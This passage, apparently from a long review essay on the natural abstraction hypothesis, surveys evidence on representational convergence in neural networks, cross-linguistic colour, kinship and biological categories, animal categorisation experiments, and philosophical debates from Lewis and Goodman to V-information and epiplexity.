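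In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest neighbours are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two networks' trees shared. After the same correction, this overlap also tended to rise with model size, and its correlation with the neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

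They then required the lengths of the shared links to match too. At one setting, a 10% mismatch cut a link's weight to about 0.39, and average alignment fell to 39% of its original level for neighbours and 35% for trees. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell below 6%. The advantage of larger models also shrank at both scales, which is more informative than the drop in alignment, because a stricter test can only lower the score.

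This is good evidence that distance matters more than scale, but the tree captures less global structure than it seems to. It always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Much of the agreement between trees could therefore be the same local agreement measured again.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation for this pattern in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. In their model, every object has a short list of attributes. Each network assigns a direction to each attribute and represents an object as a weighted sum of its attributes' directions, plus noise. The attributes are the same for every network, but the directions and weights vary. Suppose each object has ten attributes and the weights vary by up to 20% from a common value. Ignoring noise and overlap between directions,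 two objects that share eight attributes have a similarity of at least 0.51 in any network, while objects that share only two have a similarity of at most 0.29. The same pairs of objects are therefore close in every network, though their exact similarity varies.

The model also predicts that networks should agree more about things they have seen often. Bangachev and colleagues tested this with common English words and found that language models and text-embedding models aligned better on more frequent ones. The error appeared to shrink with the square root of frequency, as ordinary sampling error does, so a word four times as common would have half the error. This suggests that the networks are estimating the same thing, though it could be how people use English words. The model also assumes a shared list of attributes, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis has to explain why there is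 one.

*Unpaired translation* would be evidence that models share more of their geometry than just neighbourhoods. *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes work that translated between different models' representations without matched examples. Matched examples show where each model puts the same item, but without them a translation has to be fitted using only the overall shape of each model's cloud of points. A perfectly round cloud looks the same after any rotation, so the method can work only if the clouds are lopsided in matching ways. The researchers call this the strong Platonic representation hypothesis.

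### Untrained networks can look alike

Corrections based on shuffling can show that two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways, but not that they learned to do so. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.864 between networks with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Mutual nearest-neighbour scores were also higher for random networks (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435).

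A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, so questions with similar wording probably produce similar activity in any two untrained networks of the same general design. Shuffling the questions would destroy this similarity, so the method of Gröger and colleagues would count it as real. A test of *learned* convergence therefore needs untrained networks as a second control. This is less of a problem when comparing vision and language models, because a picture and its caption share no wording for untrained networks to pass on.

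The exact CKA figures may be unreliable because Usama and Chang did not correct for width, and their models typically have thousands of values per representation. The trained average of 0.612 is also well below their scores of 0.83 to 0.90 for trained models on easy and hard problems, so it probably depends on which layers they included. The neighbour scores are stronger evidence, since chance agreement would be below 0.01.

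They also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where the pattern reversed. Each figure is based on about 200 problems. With that many problems and a width of 2,048, which is common among the smaller models, independent random numbers would score about 0.91, so neither figure on its own is good evidence that the models are alike. The difference between the figures is more credible because a nearest-neighbour comparison also showed it.

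The largest gap was between stages of processing. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's activity could be used to predict whether its answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after. Usama and Chang infer that language models converge on how they encode a question but not on how they reason about it. This is weaker evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis than against the view that similar representations produce similar reasoning, because the hypothesis concerns which concepts learners use and allows them to use those concepts differently.

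### A shared world or shared data

Networks might also learn similar representations because people trained them on similar data. Many large language models learned from overlapping copies of the web. Vision models learned from photographs that people chose to take, usually of things people have words for, and some also learned from human labels or captions. Most of the models in these comparisons are transformers trained by similar methods. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for humanlike systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware, which could produce convergence by itself.

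Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, directly tested the effect of shared data by training pairs of small networks and varying the fraction of training examples each pair shared, from none to all. In nearly every setting, more overlap produced a higher CKA. Even at zero overlap, both training sets came from the same collection of photographs or text, so the experiment measures the effect of sharing particular examples, which is smaller than the effect of sharing human data in general.

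A second experiment kept the data fixed and changed the task. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. In one condition, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In other conditions their labels overlapped more, and with the most overlap both networks had to name shape, digit and colour. Networks whose tasks overlapped more learned more similar representations. This supports the first of the three proposed causes of convergence. It also supports the *useful* version of the natural abstraction hypothesis over the *unique* one, because networks that needed different distinctions formed different representations of the same images.

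Simulated environments reduce the human contribution. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that learn to predict what happens next in simple simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or handling a rope. Each system had a fixed image encoder and a predictor that learned from the encoder's output. The encoders were trained by different methods, but the predictors all had the same design. Over ten rounds of training, predictors with two quite different transformer encoders came to share more neighbours with a reference predictor. Early in training, systems usually agreed less in their predictors' activity than in their encoders' output, but agreement between predictors often rose later, so the similarity was not just inherited from the encoders.

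The predictor attached to ResNet, an older convolutional encoder, never moved much closer to the reference. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture. But the ResNet system also planned worst in four of the five environments, so poor learning is another possible explanation. The predictors that converged had the same design, objective and environment, and their encoders had learned from ordinary images.

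A better experiment would use a simulated world whose true variables are known. Two networks with different architectures, objectives and sensors would learn from unselected, unlabelled data from that world. In each control pair, the two networks would have the same architecture, objective and sensors, and would learn from two worlds that look alike but follow different rules. If the world causes convergence, the networks that share a world should have more similar representations than the control pairs or untrained networks.

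The same simulation could measure how much human descriptions influence the categories networks learn. Researchers could add captions from two artificial describers that categorize objects differently, for example one by shape and the other by material. If networks mainly adopt the categories of whichever describer they learn from, then agreement among today's language models may reflect their common human source. If they form the same categories despite the different captions, that would suggest the agreement comes more from the structure of the world. None of the experiments above combines these controls.

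### Comparisons with brains

Brains differ from artificial networks in hardware and learning, so similar representations in the two would be harder to attribute to shared architecture. Huh and colleagues cite earlier findings that representations in vision networks resemble recordings from the visual system. They suggest that brains and vision networks both face the problem of extracting structure from images, and note evidence that training data strongly affects the resemblance.

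*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three predictions from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains and good models both approach the same representation of reality, then language models should resemble brain activity more when they are larger, when their training is broader, and when they handle several kinds of input instead of only text. These predictions are not a clean test of the hypothesis, because human brains produced the training text, and a model that predicts it better could come to resemble brains by learning about the writers.

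In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) used electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of six people watching the same three hours of a television comedy. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers passed the recordings through 14 networks trained on EEG data, then compared the results with one another and with those of vision and language models that processed the same scenes.

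Neighbouring moments in a recording or a programme resemble each other, so two unrelated signals can seem to match only because both change slowly. To get a baseline for this chance similarity, Waehner and colleagues shifted one whole signal in time against the other. Shuffling individual moments would have destroyed the smoothness and made the baseline too low. In one comparison between EEG and vision models, the raw score rose with the size of the EEG model, but the baseline rose about as much.

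The better an EEG network's activity predicted standard features of the recordings, such as the power in each frequency band, the more similar the network was to EEG networks from other families, as measured by both nearest neighbours (p = 0.003) and CKA (p = 0.007). But these features are simple properties of the signal, so two networks that both encode them well will look alike for that reason alone. The better EEG networks also had higher CKA with language models, but not consistently with vision models. Nearest neighbours showed no consistent trend with either. This is roughly the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found for pictures and captions. The data cover only six participants and one programme, so it is too early to say which pattern is typical of brains.

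### Theories of convergence

A theory of convergence has to cover learners whose predictions are similar but not identical. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks when such learners must have similar internal states. A *transducer* is a model with hidden states that receives an action, produces an observation and moves to a new state. It can represent a learner's picture of its environment.

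Without further restrictions, some simple behaviours have implementations that no approximate mapping connects. The result is more positive for *linear* transducers, whose state is a vector that each step updates linearly. If a finite linear transducer can produce a behaviour, then every smallest-possible linear transducer whose behaviour is close enough to it maps approximately onto the smallest one for the behaviour itself, with an error proportional to the difference between the two behaviours. A similar result holds, under extra conditions, for *predictive* transducers, in which the current state, action and observation determine the next state. The states of the smallest predictive transducer are the causal states of computational mechanics.

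These results are less sensitive to small disagreements between agents than the natural latents theory, in which such a disagreement can leave two agents with entirely different latents. But they apply only to the smallest models, and a trained network usually has far more capacity than it needs. It is also not established that networks generally contain transducers of the right kind, although Cifuentes cites experiments that found predictive states in some networks.

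*Representing Beauty* cites a different kind of theorem, by Vafidis and colleagues, which states that agents solving many tasks optimally by accumulating evidence must develop disentangled representations. This conclusion goes beyond similar geometry, but the theorem covers one class of tasks and assumes optimal performance.

### Similar geometry and shared concepts

Even perfect scores on these measures would not show that two networks use the same concepts. One network might store a gear's speed and temperature while another stores the rotated blends from the discussion of factor analysis. Every distance would then be the same, CKA would be 1 and all the neighbours would match, but only the first network would have a separate variable for speed. Linear transducers leave the same ambiguity, because the smallest one is unique only up to an invertible change of coordinates.

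Two networks can also have the same variables but different geometry. Suppose both have separate variables for a gear's speed and temperature, but one scales speed up a hundredfold. Distances between gears in that network will depend almost entirely on speed, so a gear's nearest neighbours will differ between the two networks. Similar geometry is therefore evidence that two networks keep much of the same information and give it similar prominence. Like the theorems about natural latents, it doesn't show how that information divides into concepts.

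A network may also carry information without using it. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activity whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the classifier to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the corresponding information from a model changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers, depending on the problems selected. Because the shared signal was weak, the result is only weak evidence about whether networks use concepts they share more firmly, such as "dog" or "red".

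## Studies of how people across cultures sort the world

Brains and artificial networks differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why their representations agree or disagree. Human populations are easier to compare because they belong to one species and live on one planet, but differ in language and way of life. If the world largely determines which categories are worth having, people who have had little contact with one another should still sort it in similar ways.

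### Colour names

Colour is a demanding test because hues shade into one another without clear boundaries. In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay claimed that every language draws its basic colour terms from the same 11 categories and acquires them in a partly fixed order. Terms for dark and light come first, then red, then green and yellow, then blue.

Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, list the objections to Berlin and Kay's study. It compared only 20 languages. Seventeen of the 20 were written languages of industrial societies, most were represented by a single speaker, and all the speakers also knew English. Berlin and Kay also looked for clusters by eye, and people readily see clusters in random points.

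The World Color Survey began in 1976 in response to these objections. Fieldworkers showed 330 colour chips, one at a time, to speakers of 110 unwritten languages and asked them to name the colour of each. According to Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* (2015), the languages came from 45 families, and an average of 24 speakers took part per language.

Kay and Regier used these data to test whether colour terms from different languages cluster. They calculated the average colour that each term named, found the nearest term in every other language, and added up the distances. They then made 1,000 artificial versions of the survey by rotating each language's whole set of terms around the colour circle by a random amount. This keeps the spacing between a language's own terms but removes any agreement between languages. The real terms clustered more tightly than those in any artificial version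 and were closer to the terms in Berlin and Kay's languages. On average, 153 individual speakers' category centres fell on each of the 11 chips at the centre of an English basic term, compared with 61 on each other chip.

That ratio of 2.5 shows a clear tendency, but it leaves a lot of variation. Most of the surveyed languages have a single word for green and blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, remember the difference between two colours better when a boundary between Berinmo colour words separates them, but not when only an English boundary does. English speakers show the reverse. Some researchers conclude that colour categories are largely conventions of particular languages. Kay and Cook reply that the languages usually cited as exceptions fit the general pattern in statistical tests, though a few others violate it.

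Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, found that Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania left many colours unnamed and often disagreed about what to call the rest. The colour categories common in other languages appeared only in the patterns of individual speakers' terms. The Himba of Namibia have recently added terms for green and brown to their five major colour terms. Mylonas, Caparos and Davidoff, in *Augmenting a colour lexicon*, attribute this change mainly to culture, with perception playing at most a limited part.

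### Simple and accurate vocabularies

A single word for all colours would be easy to learn but useless for telling them apart. More words make a language more precise, but 330 would be hard to learn. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, measured this trade-off between complexity and accuracy with the information bottleneck method. Complexity is how much information a word keeps about the colour the speaker has in mind, and accuracy is how much information it gives a listener. Each value of β, the weight on accuracy, has a best possible vocabulary.

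Real vocabularies came close to the best possible for values of β averaging 1.03. At that value, an extra bit of complexity adds about 0.97 bits of accuracy. To check whether this standard was too easy to meet, Zaslavsky and colleagues rotated each language's categories to 39 other positions around the colour circle. For 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary beat all 39 alternatives.

Small increases in β split the categories one after another, producing vocabularies that range from a few terms to roughly those of English. The calculation's main error is that it makes yellow one of the earliest categories, while real languages with few terms usually have black, white and red as their main categories.

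These results fit the *useful* version of the natural abstraction hypothesis better than the *unique* one, because they suggest there are many good vocabularies rather than a single correct one. They also depend on how people see colours and which colours they need to mention. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured the distance between colours by how different they look to people, and used the naming data to estimate how often people need to mention each colour. When they gave every colour equal weight instead, their measure of mismatch between predicted and actual naming rose from 0.18 to 0.39.

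Biology may directly explain the boundary between warm colours, such as red and orange, and cool ones, such as green and blue. Discover's *Even monkeys can tell red from grue* describes work by Xiao and colleagues in which this boundary matched the relative response of two of the eye's three types of cone cell. An animal or camera with different sensors would not have this reason to divide colours there.

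Efficient vocabularies can develop without anyone planning them. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, simulated neural-network agents that learned colour words from one another and used them to communicate. The agents' vocabularies became efficient and similar to human ones, a result that learning alone or communication alone produced less clearly. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports a similar trend in people who learned and passed on invented colour words. The participants already knew English, so the experimenters allowed only two to six terms to limit its influence.

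### Plants and animals

Living things come in clusters because they inherit their features from common ancestors. People sorting birds therefore find many existing gaps between groups, unlike people sorting colours.

Communities around the world draw some of the same boundaries between organisms. *Can Community Members Identify Tropical Tree Species* summarises research on folk classification, which is how people who aren't taxonomists sort organisms. All languages seem to arrange organisms in a hierarchy of groups that mostly don't overlap, and the groups are about as broad as a scientific genus, such as the oaks. In *Folk taxonomy and indigenous names for frogs in Zululand, South Africa*, local names matched genera or families and were fewer than the scientific categories. People in Zululand sorted the frogs by habits, habitat and appearance, whereas taxonomists try to sort them by ancestry.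 These different methods produce similar groups, which is good evidence that the clusters exist among the frogs themselves.

Agreement is weaker below the genus, where usefulness matters more. People often divide culturally important plants into many named kinds and lump together those they care less about. *Indigenous biosystematics of yams (Dioscorea spp.) in Southwest Ethiopia* describes farmers who name varieties of yam and even divisions within a variety.

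A hierarchy also doesn't capture everything people do with their categories. According to *Alternative ways of representing Zapotec and Cuicatec folk classification of birds*, people in Oaxaca, Mexico, group birds in daily life in ways that the standard hierarchy represents poorly. *Folkbotanical classification*, on plants in a region of Switzerland, notes that categories based on form and categories based on use often overlap too much to separate cleanly. The shared hierarchy may therefore be one of several ways of organising this knowledge.

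### Objects, places, relatives and feelings

Names for body parts also tend to follow natural boundaries, the joints, and many languages distinguish walking from running, where the mechanics of gait change abruptly. But languages don't always use separate words for things on either side of a visible boundary. Zaslavsky and colleagues point out that English distinguishes "hand" from "arm" and "wood" from "tree", while some languages use a single word for each pair.

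Languages differ more in how they name artefacts. English distinguishes chairs from sofas by how many people they seat, while Chinese distinguishes hard seats from padded ones, whatever their size. Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999) studied 60 household containers with speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. The three groups drew the boundaries between names differently. For example, some things that English speakers call bottles are not *botellas* in Spanish. But the groups largely agreed about which containers were similar, so comparing only names would underestimate how much they had in common.

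Spatial terms vary in a similar way. English speakers put a ring *on* a finger and a cassette *in* its case, but Korean speakers can use the same verb for both because both fit tightly. *Color categories*, a paper sympathetic to the view that language shapes thought, cites studies linking differences between languages to differences in memory or perceived similarity for space, number, artefacts and motion. The container study is evidence that such effects are not universal.

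Languages differ in which distinctions their kinship terms make, but the systems often have a similar form. Sex and relative age give four kinds of sibling. English distinguishes siblings only by sex, with "brother" and "sister", while other languages distinguish them only by age or name all four kinds. Kemp (2026) argues in *Symmetry in category systems across languages* that people prefer systems that treat opposites alike. A language with words for older brother, older sister and younger sibling divides older siblings by sex but not younger ones. Any system with three categories treats at least one of the distinctions unevenly. Consistent with Kemp's argument, three-term systems were less common than those with two or four terms among 1,172 sibling systems.

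The same idea implies an odd number of names for days around the present, because "today" sits in the middle. In 157 such systems, the most common number was five, covering today and the two days on either side. Names for seasons tended to come in even numbers, as the theory implies, but the evidence for phases of the moon was inconclusive. Kemp's test counts categories without comparing their boundaries, so two languages with four seasons would count as alike even if they divided the year at different dates.

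Languages group emotions differently but share a broad structure. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) searched 2,474 languages for words that cover two emotions. A Persian word covers both grief and regret, for example, while a word in a dialect of Dargwa, spoken in the Caucasus, covers grief and anxiety. These groupings differed considerably between language families, though neighbouring families were more alike. In every family, the main divisions were between pleasant and unpleasant feelings and between calm and aroused ones.

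Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings from many domains across 41 languages. For each word, they found the other words people use in similar contexts, then checked whether its translations had corresponding neighbours. Words for number, quantity and kinship aligned best. Words for artefacts, common actions and natural kinds, including plants and animals, aligned much less well.

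The low score for natural kinds need not conflict with the research on folk biology, because the two measure different things. Two communities can use their words for "dog" for exactly the same animals but talk about dogs in different contexts, perhaps as pets in one and hunting companions in the other. People agree best about which things a word covers when those things form sharp clusters. Where there are no sharp clusters, as with colour, shared senses help people agree. Agreement about how words relate is highest when the words help define one another, as "mother" and "daughter" do. Artefacts do poorly on both measures, perhaps because people can make objects of almost any form between a bottle and a jar.

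### Infants and other animals

Agreement among people is only weak evidence about other kinds of mind, because people have similar eyes, brains and bodily needs, and they borrow ideas from one another. Thompson and colleagues found that word meanings aligned better between languages that were related, geographically close or spoken by similar cultures. Disagreement is more informative because it occurs despite what people share. People's disagreement about how to sort chairs and containers counts against the unique version of the hypothesis.

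Studies of infants can partly separate the effects of language from those of human biology, but they can't separate the effects of biology from those of the structure of the world. *The origin of color categories* (Garside, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that infants already divide colours into categories, possibly along lines set by the retina. The separation from language is only partial because the infants were at least several months old and had lived among people and their coloured objects.

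Garside and colleagues therefore tested four macaques, which have nearly the same colour vision as humans but no language. In each of 209,456 trials, a monkey saw a coloured disc and, after a short delay, had to pick the same colour from four options. If the monkeys had a colour category, their mistakes should lean towards the colour at its centre. At first, the monkeys seemed to share two categories, one peach and one teal.

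The monkeys' mistakes suggested that the colours near teal look more alike than the experimenters assumed, not that teal is a category. A category should make monkeys mistake a neighbouring colour for teal more often than they mistake teal for its neighbour, while uneven spacing between colours should make both mistakes equally common. A model based on uneven spacing fitted the monkeys' choices better than one based on categories in all 100 resamplings of the data, but the category model fitted the human data better. This suggests that colour vision alone doesn't produce shared categories, although most of the human data came from a version of the task with a continuous ring of colours instead of four options.

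One monkey did seem to have its own colour category, centred on pea green, so language may not be necessary for forming one. Experience could give an animal a reason to form categories. Feibes, Loggia and colleagues, in *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, trained two macaques over nine years to associate colours with twelve shapes, and report that the monkeys acquired colour categories. Other species may also have them. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* describes pigeons that switched from one colour match to another at nearly the same hues even after training on different colours, but notes that the macaque results cast doubt on such findings.

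Monkeys are more like people in how they sort objects. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which three monkeys learned more than ten ways of sorting pictures over about 315,000 trials. They learned common distinctions, such as animate versus inanimate, within two or three days and applied them to kinds of object they hadn't seen in training. When the researchers divided the pictures at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalised poorly. The researchers chose the categories and rewarded correct answers, so the monkeys might not have formed these categories unprompted. But the difference in learning is evidence that some categories are easier than others for a learner without language.

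People generalised the distinction between Eastern and Western cultural objects well, but the monkeys failed to. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' choices most resembled those of artificial networks trained only on images, while human choices were closer to those of networks trained to match images with language. Some of the categories that people share with language-trained networks may therefore come from human culture, which those networks learn from text.

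## Philosophical arguments about whether categories belong to the world or the observer

When monkeys and people sort pictures alike, the cause could be the world they share or their similar eyes and brains. Philosophers have disputed the general question since antiquity. Realists hold that some categories follow divisions that exist whether or not anybody notices them. Their opponents hold that the divisions depend on the language, interests or abilities of whoever draws them. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires more than realism, because learners could track different real divisions and so share few concepts.

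### Joints, clusters and patterns

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates recommends dividing a subject at its natural joints. David Lewis developed a modern version of this idea in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Any collection of things, even a random one, has some property that only its members share, if only the property of belonging to that collection. Lewis proposed that a small number of properties are *perfectly natural*, and that things sharing one of them really do resemble each other. His candidates came from physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

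This explains why electrons make a better category than an arbitrary collection, but it helps less with trees, because a definition of "tree" in terms of mass and charge would be very long, and so would the definitions of many useless categories.

Richard Boyd's account, developed largly for biological species, suits everyday categories better. Dogs tend to have fur, four legs, a keen nose and a bark. None of these is essential, since a three-legged dog that never barks is still a dog. They occur together because mechanisms such as common ancestry and interbreeding keep producing them together. Someone who recognises a dog from a few of these properties can therefore predict the others.

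Boyd's kinds resemble natural latents, because a kind explains why its properties go together and an observer can infer the kind from some of them. But Boyd also requires a mechanism that keeps the properties together. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look much alike but have different chemical compositions. Jade might be a good latent for someone who only looks at polished stones, but it isn't one of Boyd's kinds, because no single mechanism produces both minerals.

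In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs are real, and approached the question through abstract objects. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but scientists have good reason to take it seriously. Dennett's "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, is just as well defined but of no use to anyone. He wanted a test based on patterns that would explain this difference.

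Dennett's main example is a set of six pictures, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed the same five black squares in each picture, but with random errors in some of the dots. Sending a picture dot by dot, as a *bit map*, takes 900 bits. One can instead describe the squares and then list the exceptions. Dennett considers a pattern real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The table gives the approximate number of bits needed to list the exceptions with an efficient code. Describing the squares would take a few dozen more.

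| Dots with errors | Bits to list the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50%, the squares have disappeared, and mentioning them only makes the description longer.

The test does not depend on what people notice. If someone rewrote the picture that has 10% errors as hexadecimal digits, few readers would see a pattern, though the data would be the same. Dennett adds that creatures with other senses or interests might readily see patterns that we miss.

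The test is also very easy to pass. A description of the picture with 1% errors could mention only the first black square and copy out the other 800 dots one by one. It would still be shorter than the bit map, so it too would describe a real pattern. Dennett calls his position mild realism, but it is too weak to support convergence, because two learners could each find real patterns in the same picture without finding the same ones.

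### Grue, onions and lilies

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) argues that evidence alone does not determine which categories we should use. A thing is *grue* if someone first examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" implies that an emerald first examined in 2050 will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that it will be blue.

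Goodman argued that we can't reject grue just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Let *bleen* mean blue if first examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define green, as "grue if first examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen". Preferring the shortest description doesn't settle the matter, since the length of a description depends on the language. Goodman's own answer was that we should prefer "green" because people have used it in so many past predictions, which bases the preference on a fact about people.

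The theory of natural latents doesn't solve this riddle. Its translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply if Alice expects emeralds in 2050 to be green and Bob expects them to be blue. If Bob speaks of grue but makes the same predictions as Alice, he expects those emeralds to be bleen, and he has the same concept as Alice but describes it more clumsily.

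A better answer is that a physical learner needs simpler machinery to detect green than to detect grue. A coloured filter is enough for green, whereas a grue detector must also track the date. This doesn't refute Goodman, because a determined sceptic could redescribe the filter's parts in grue-like terms. But it gives evolved animals and trained networks a practical reason to prefer green, which is all the natural abstraction hypothesis requires.

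John Dupré's challenge is harder to meet because he accepts that categories are real. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), he defends *promiscuous realism*, the view that there are many legitimate ways to classify the same things, none of them privileged. Botanists traditionally put onions and garlic in the lily family with tulips, but a cook has no use for that grouping. Both the botanist and the cook rely on real properties of the plants, but their categories cut across each other.

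A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly called the strong form of the hypothesis "pretty much false". The commenter argued that different cultures, academic fields and even researchers within one field form different abstractions, although people have nearly identical brains. The studies of colour words and household containers partly support this.

Dupré's examples are good evidence against the *unique* version of the hypothesis but are compatible with the *useful* one. They also don't show that every real category is equally valuable. Knowing a plant's family helps to predict its anatomy, chemistry and pests, while knowing that it is a vegetable mostly helps to predict how people cook and eat it. A learner that doesn't know in advance what it will have to predict therefore has reason to learn the plant's family.

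### Different goals, different summaries

Dupré's botanist and cook disagree because they have different aims. When aims differ, the best summary for one observer can be of little use to another, even if both see exactly the same things. Suppose four lamps stand in a square, each on or off with equal probability, independently of the others. Alice has to report how many lamps in the top row are on, and Bob has to report how many are on in the left column. Each count carries 1.5 bits of information, but the row and column share only one lamp, so Alice's count gives just 0.25 bits about Bob's.

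One reply is that capable agents have many goals and so need summaries that serve all of them. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that the formal definition of an abstraction resembles that of an *instrumental goal*, something worth having because it serves many other aims.

The lamp example shows that this reply isn't enough by itself. Suppose Alice might have to report the count for either row or either column. A summary that covers all four counts takes 3.875 bits, while the full state of the lamps takes 4. Her summary agrees with that of everyone else who faces the same range of tasks, but only because it keeps almost all the information about the lamps.

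Distance makes the shared summary smaller. Suppose the lamps shine through frosted glass onto a distant wall, where only their total brightness matters. Anyone whose goals concern the wall needs to know at most how many lamps are on, which is 2.03 bits of information. Someone who only cares whether the wall is completely dark needs less. The number of lit lamps is therefore the natural summary for agents with many goals at a distance.

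In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) used a gas to illustrate the objection to Wentworth. Pressure seems useful because people care about large-scale patterns, but someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule would apparently have no use for it. Wentworth answered that chaos soon leaves this person with no better option. Knowing roughly where the molecule is now helps predict its position over a very short interval. But once collisions have scrambled the details, nobody without extraordinarily precise earlier measurements can predict its position any better than the pressure, temperature and volume allow, even though those three quantities may by then provide almost no information about it.

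That reply answers the objection for goals that tracking finer details wouldn't help anyone achieve. For goals that depend on the very near future, or on nearby or easily measured details, it only narrows the objection. Wentworth therefore added an argument about general intelligence. In some games, players don't learn how to win until late, so early on they do best to gather information, resources and general-purpose tools. An agent with similarly open-ended aims has reason to learn many natural abstractions and to pick up others when it needs them.

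This plausibly explains why people can learn about honeybee dances, which have no direct bearing on most human lives. But decoding those dances took years of deliberate study, and bees will never study people. What narrow learners learn therefore still depends on their goals. Wentworth also states part of the hypothesis as the observation that "we can pick the chunks" of the world so that the summaries are short. Someone has to pick those chunks, and in the lamp example that meant deciding that the wall was what mattered.

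### Information that a limited reader can use

Two agents with the same goals and the same data may differ in what they can compute. The one-way permutation discussed earlier is an extreme case, because the scrambled data contain all the original information but nobody can practically unscramble them. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure of information that accounts for differences in what agents can compute.

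They start with a set V of the prediction rules that an agent is able to use. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any rule in V achieves when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the agent doesn't see X. The usable information, or *V-information*, is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose Y is a fair bit. A sender tosses a fair coin and transmits two bits, the first recording the toss and the second recording whether Y matches it. Together they reveal Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but either bit alone gives no information about Y. For a reader limited to rules that use only one of the two bits, the V-information is therefore zero. If a helper combines the two bits into one that equals Y, the V-information rises to 1 bit.

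Processing data can never increase ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes it a poor guide to learning, where the main purpose of processing is to make information easier to use, as decrypting a message does. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) gives a less drastic example of processing that changes usability, in which translating a text into a language with a very complex grammar makes its content harder for the same reader to extract.

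*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as "observer-relative". If we used it to define natural latents, a latent could be natural for Alice but not for Bob, because she might be able to recover it from each observable when he could not. V-information also depends on direction. For a one-way permutation, it is much higher from the original to the scrambled version than in reverse.

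Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply a similar idea to a whole body of data, without choosing anything in particular to predict. They return to the two-part code, but allow only programs that finish within a time limit T. The best program P is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average cost of encoding the data with it. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, a measure of how much structure an observer with that much time can learn. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

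A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string that looks random. An observer with unlimited time would assign the string no more entropy than the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any observer whose computing time is limited to a fixed power of the string's length, a cryptographically secure generator's output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no learnable structure. This is awkward for Dennett's test, under which a pattern is real even if nobody can find it. Dennett used a pseudorandom generator to produce the errors in his pictures. A large enough picture of such noise would have a short description, the program and its seed, so by his test it would contain a real pattern that no practical observer could detect.

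Simple rules can also produce structure that only limited observers need to learn. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells changes according to a fixed rule, and small shapes called gliders travel across it. An observer with unlimited time could apply the rule repeatedly and never need the concept of a glider, but one with less time has to learn what gliders are, how they move and what happens when they collide.

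How much there is to learn depends on the system. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. Under one rule, the models quickly learned nearly everything. Under another, they made no progress, because the result looked random to them. Under a third, they kept improving with more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high.

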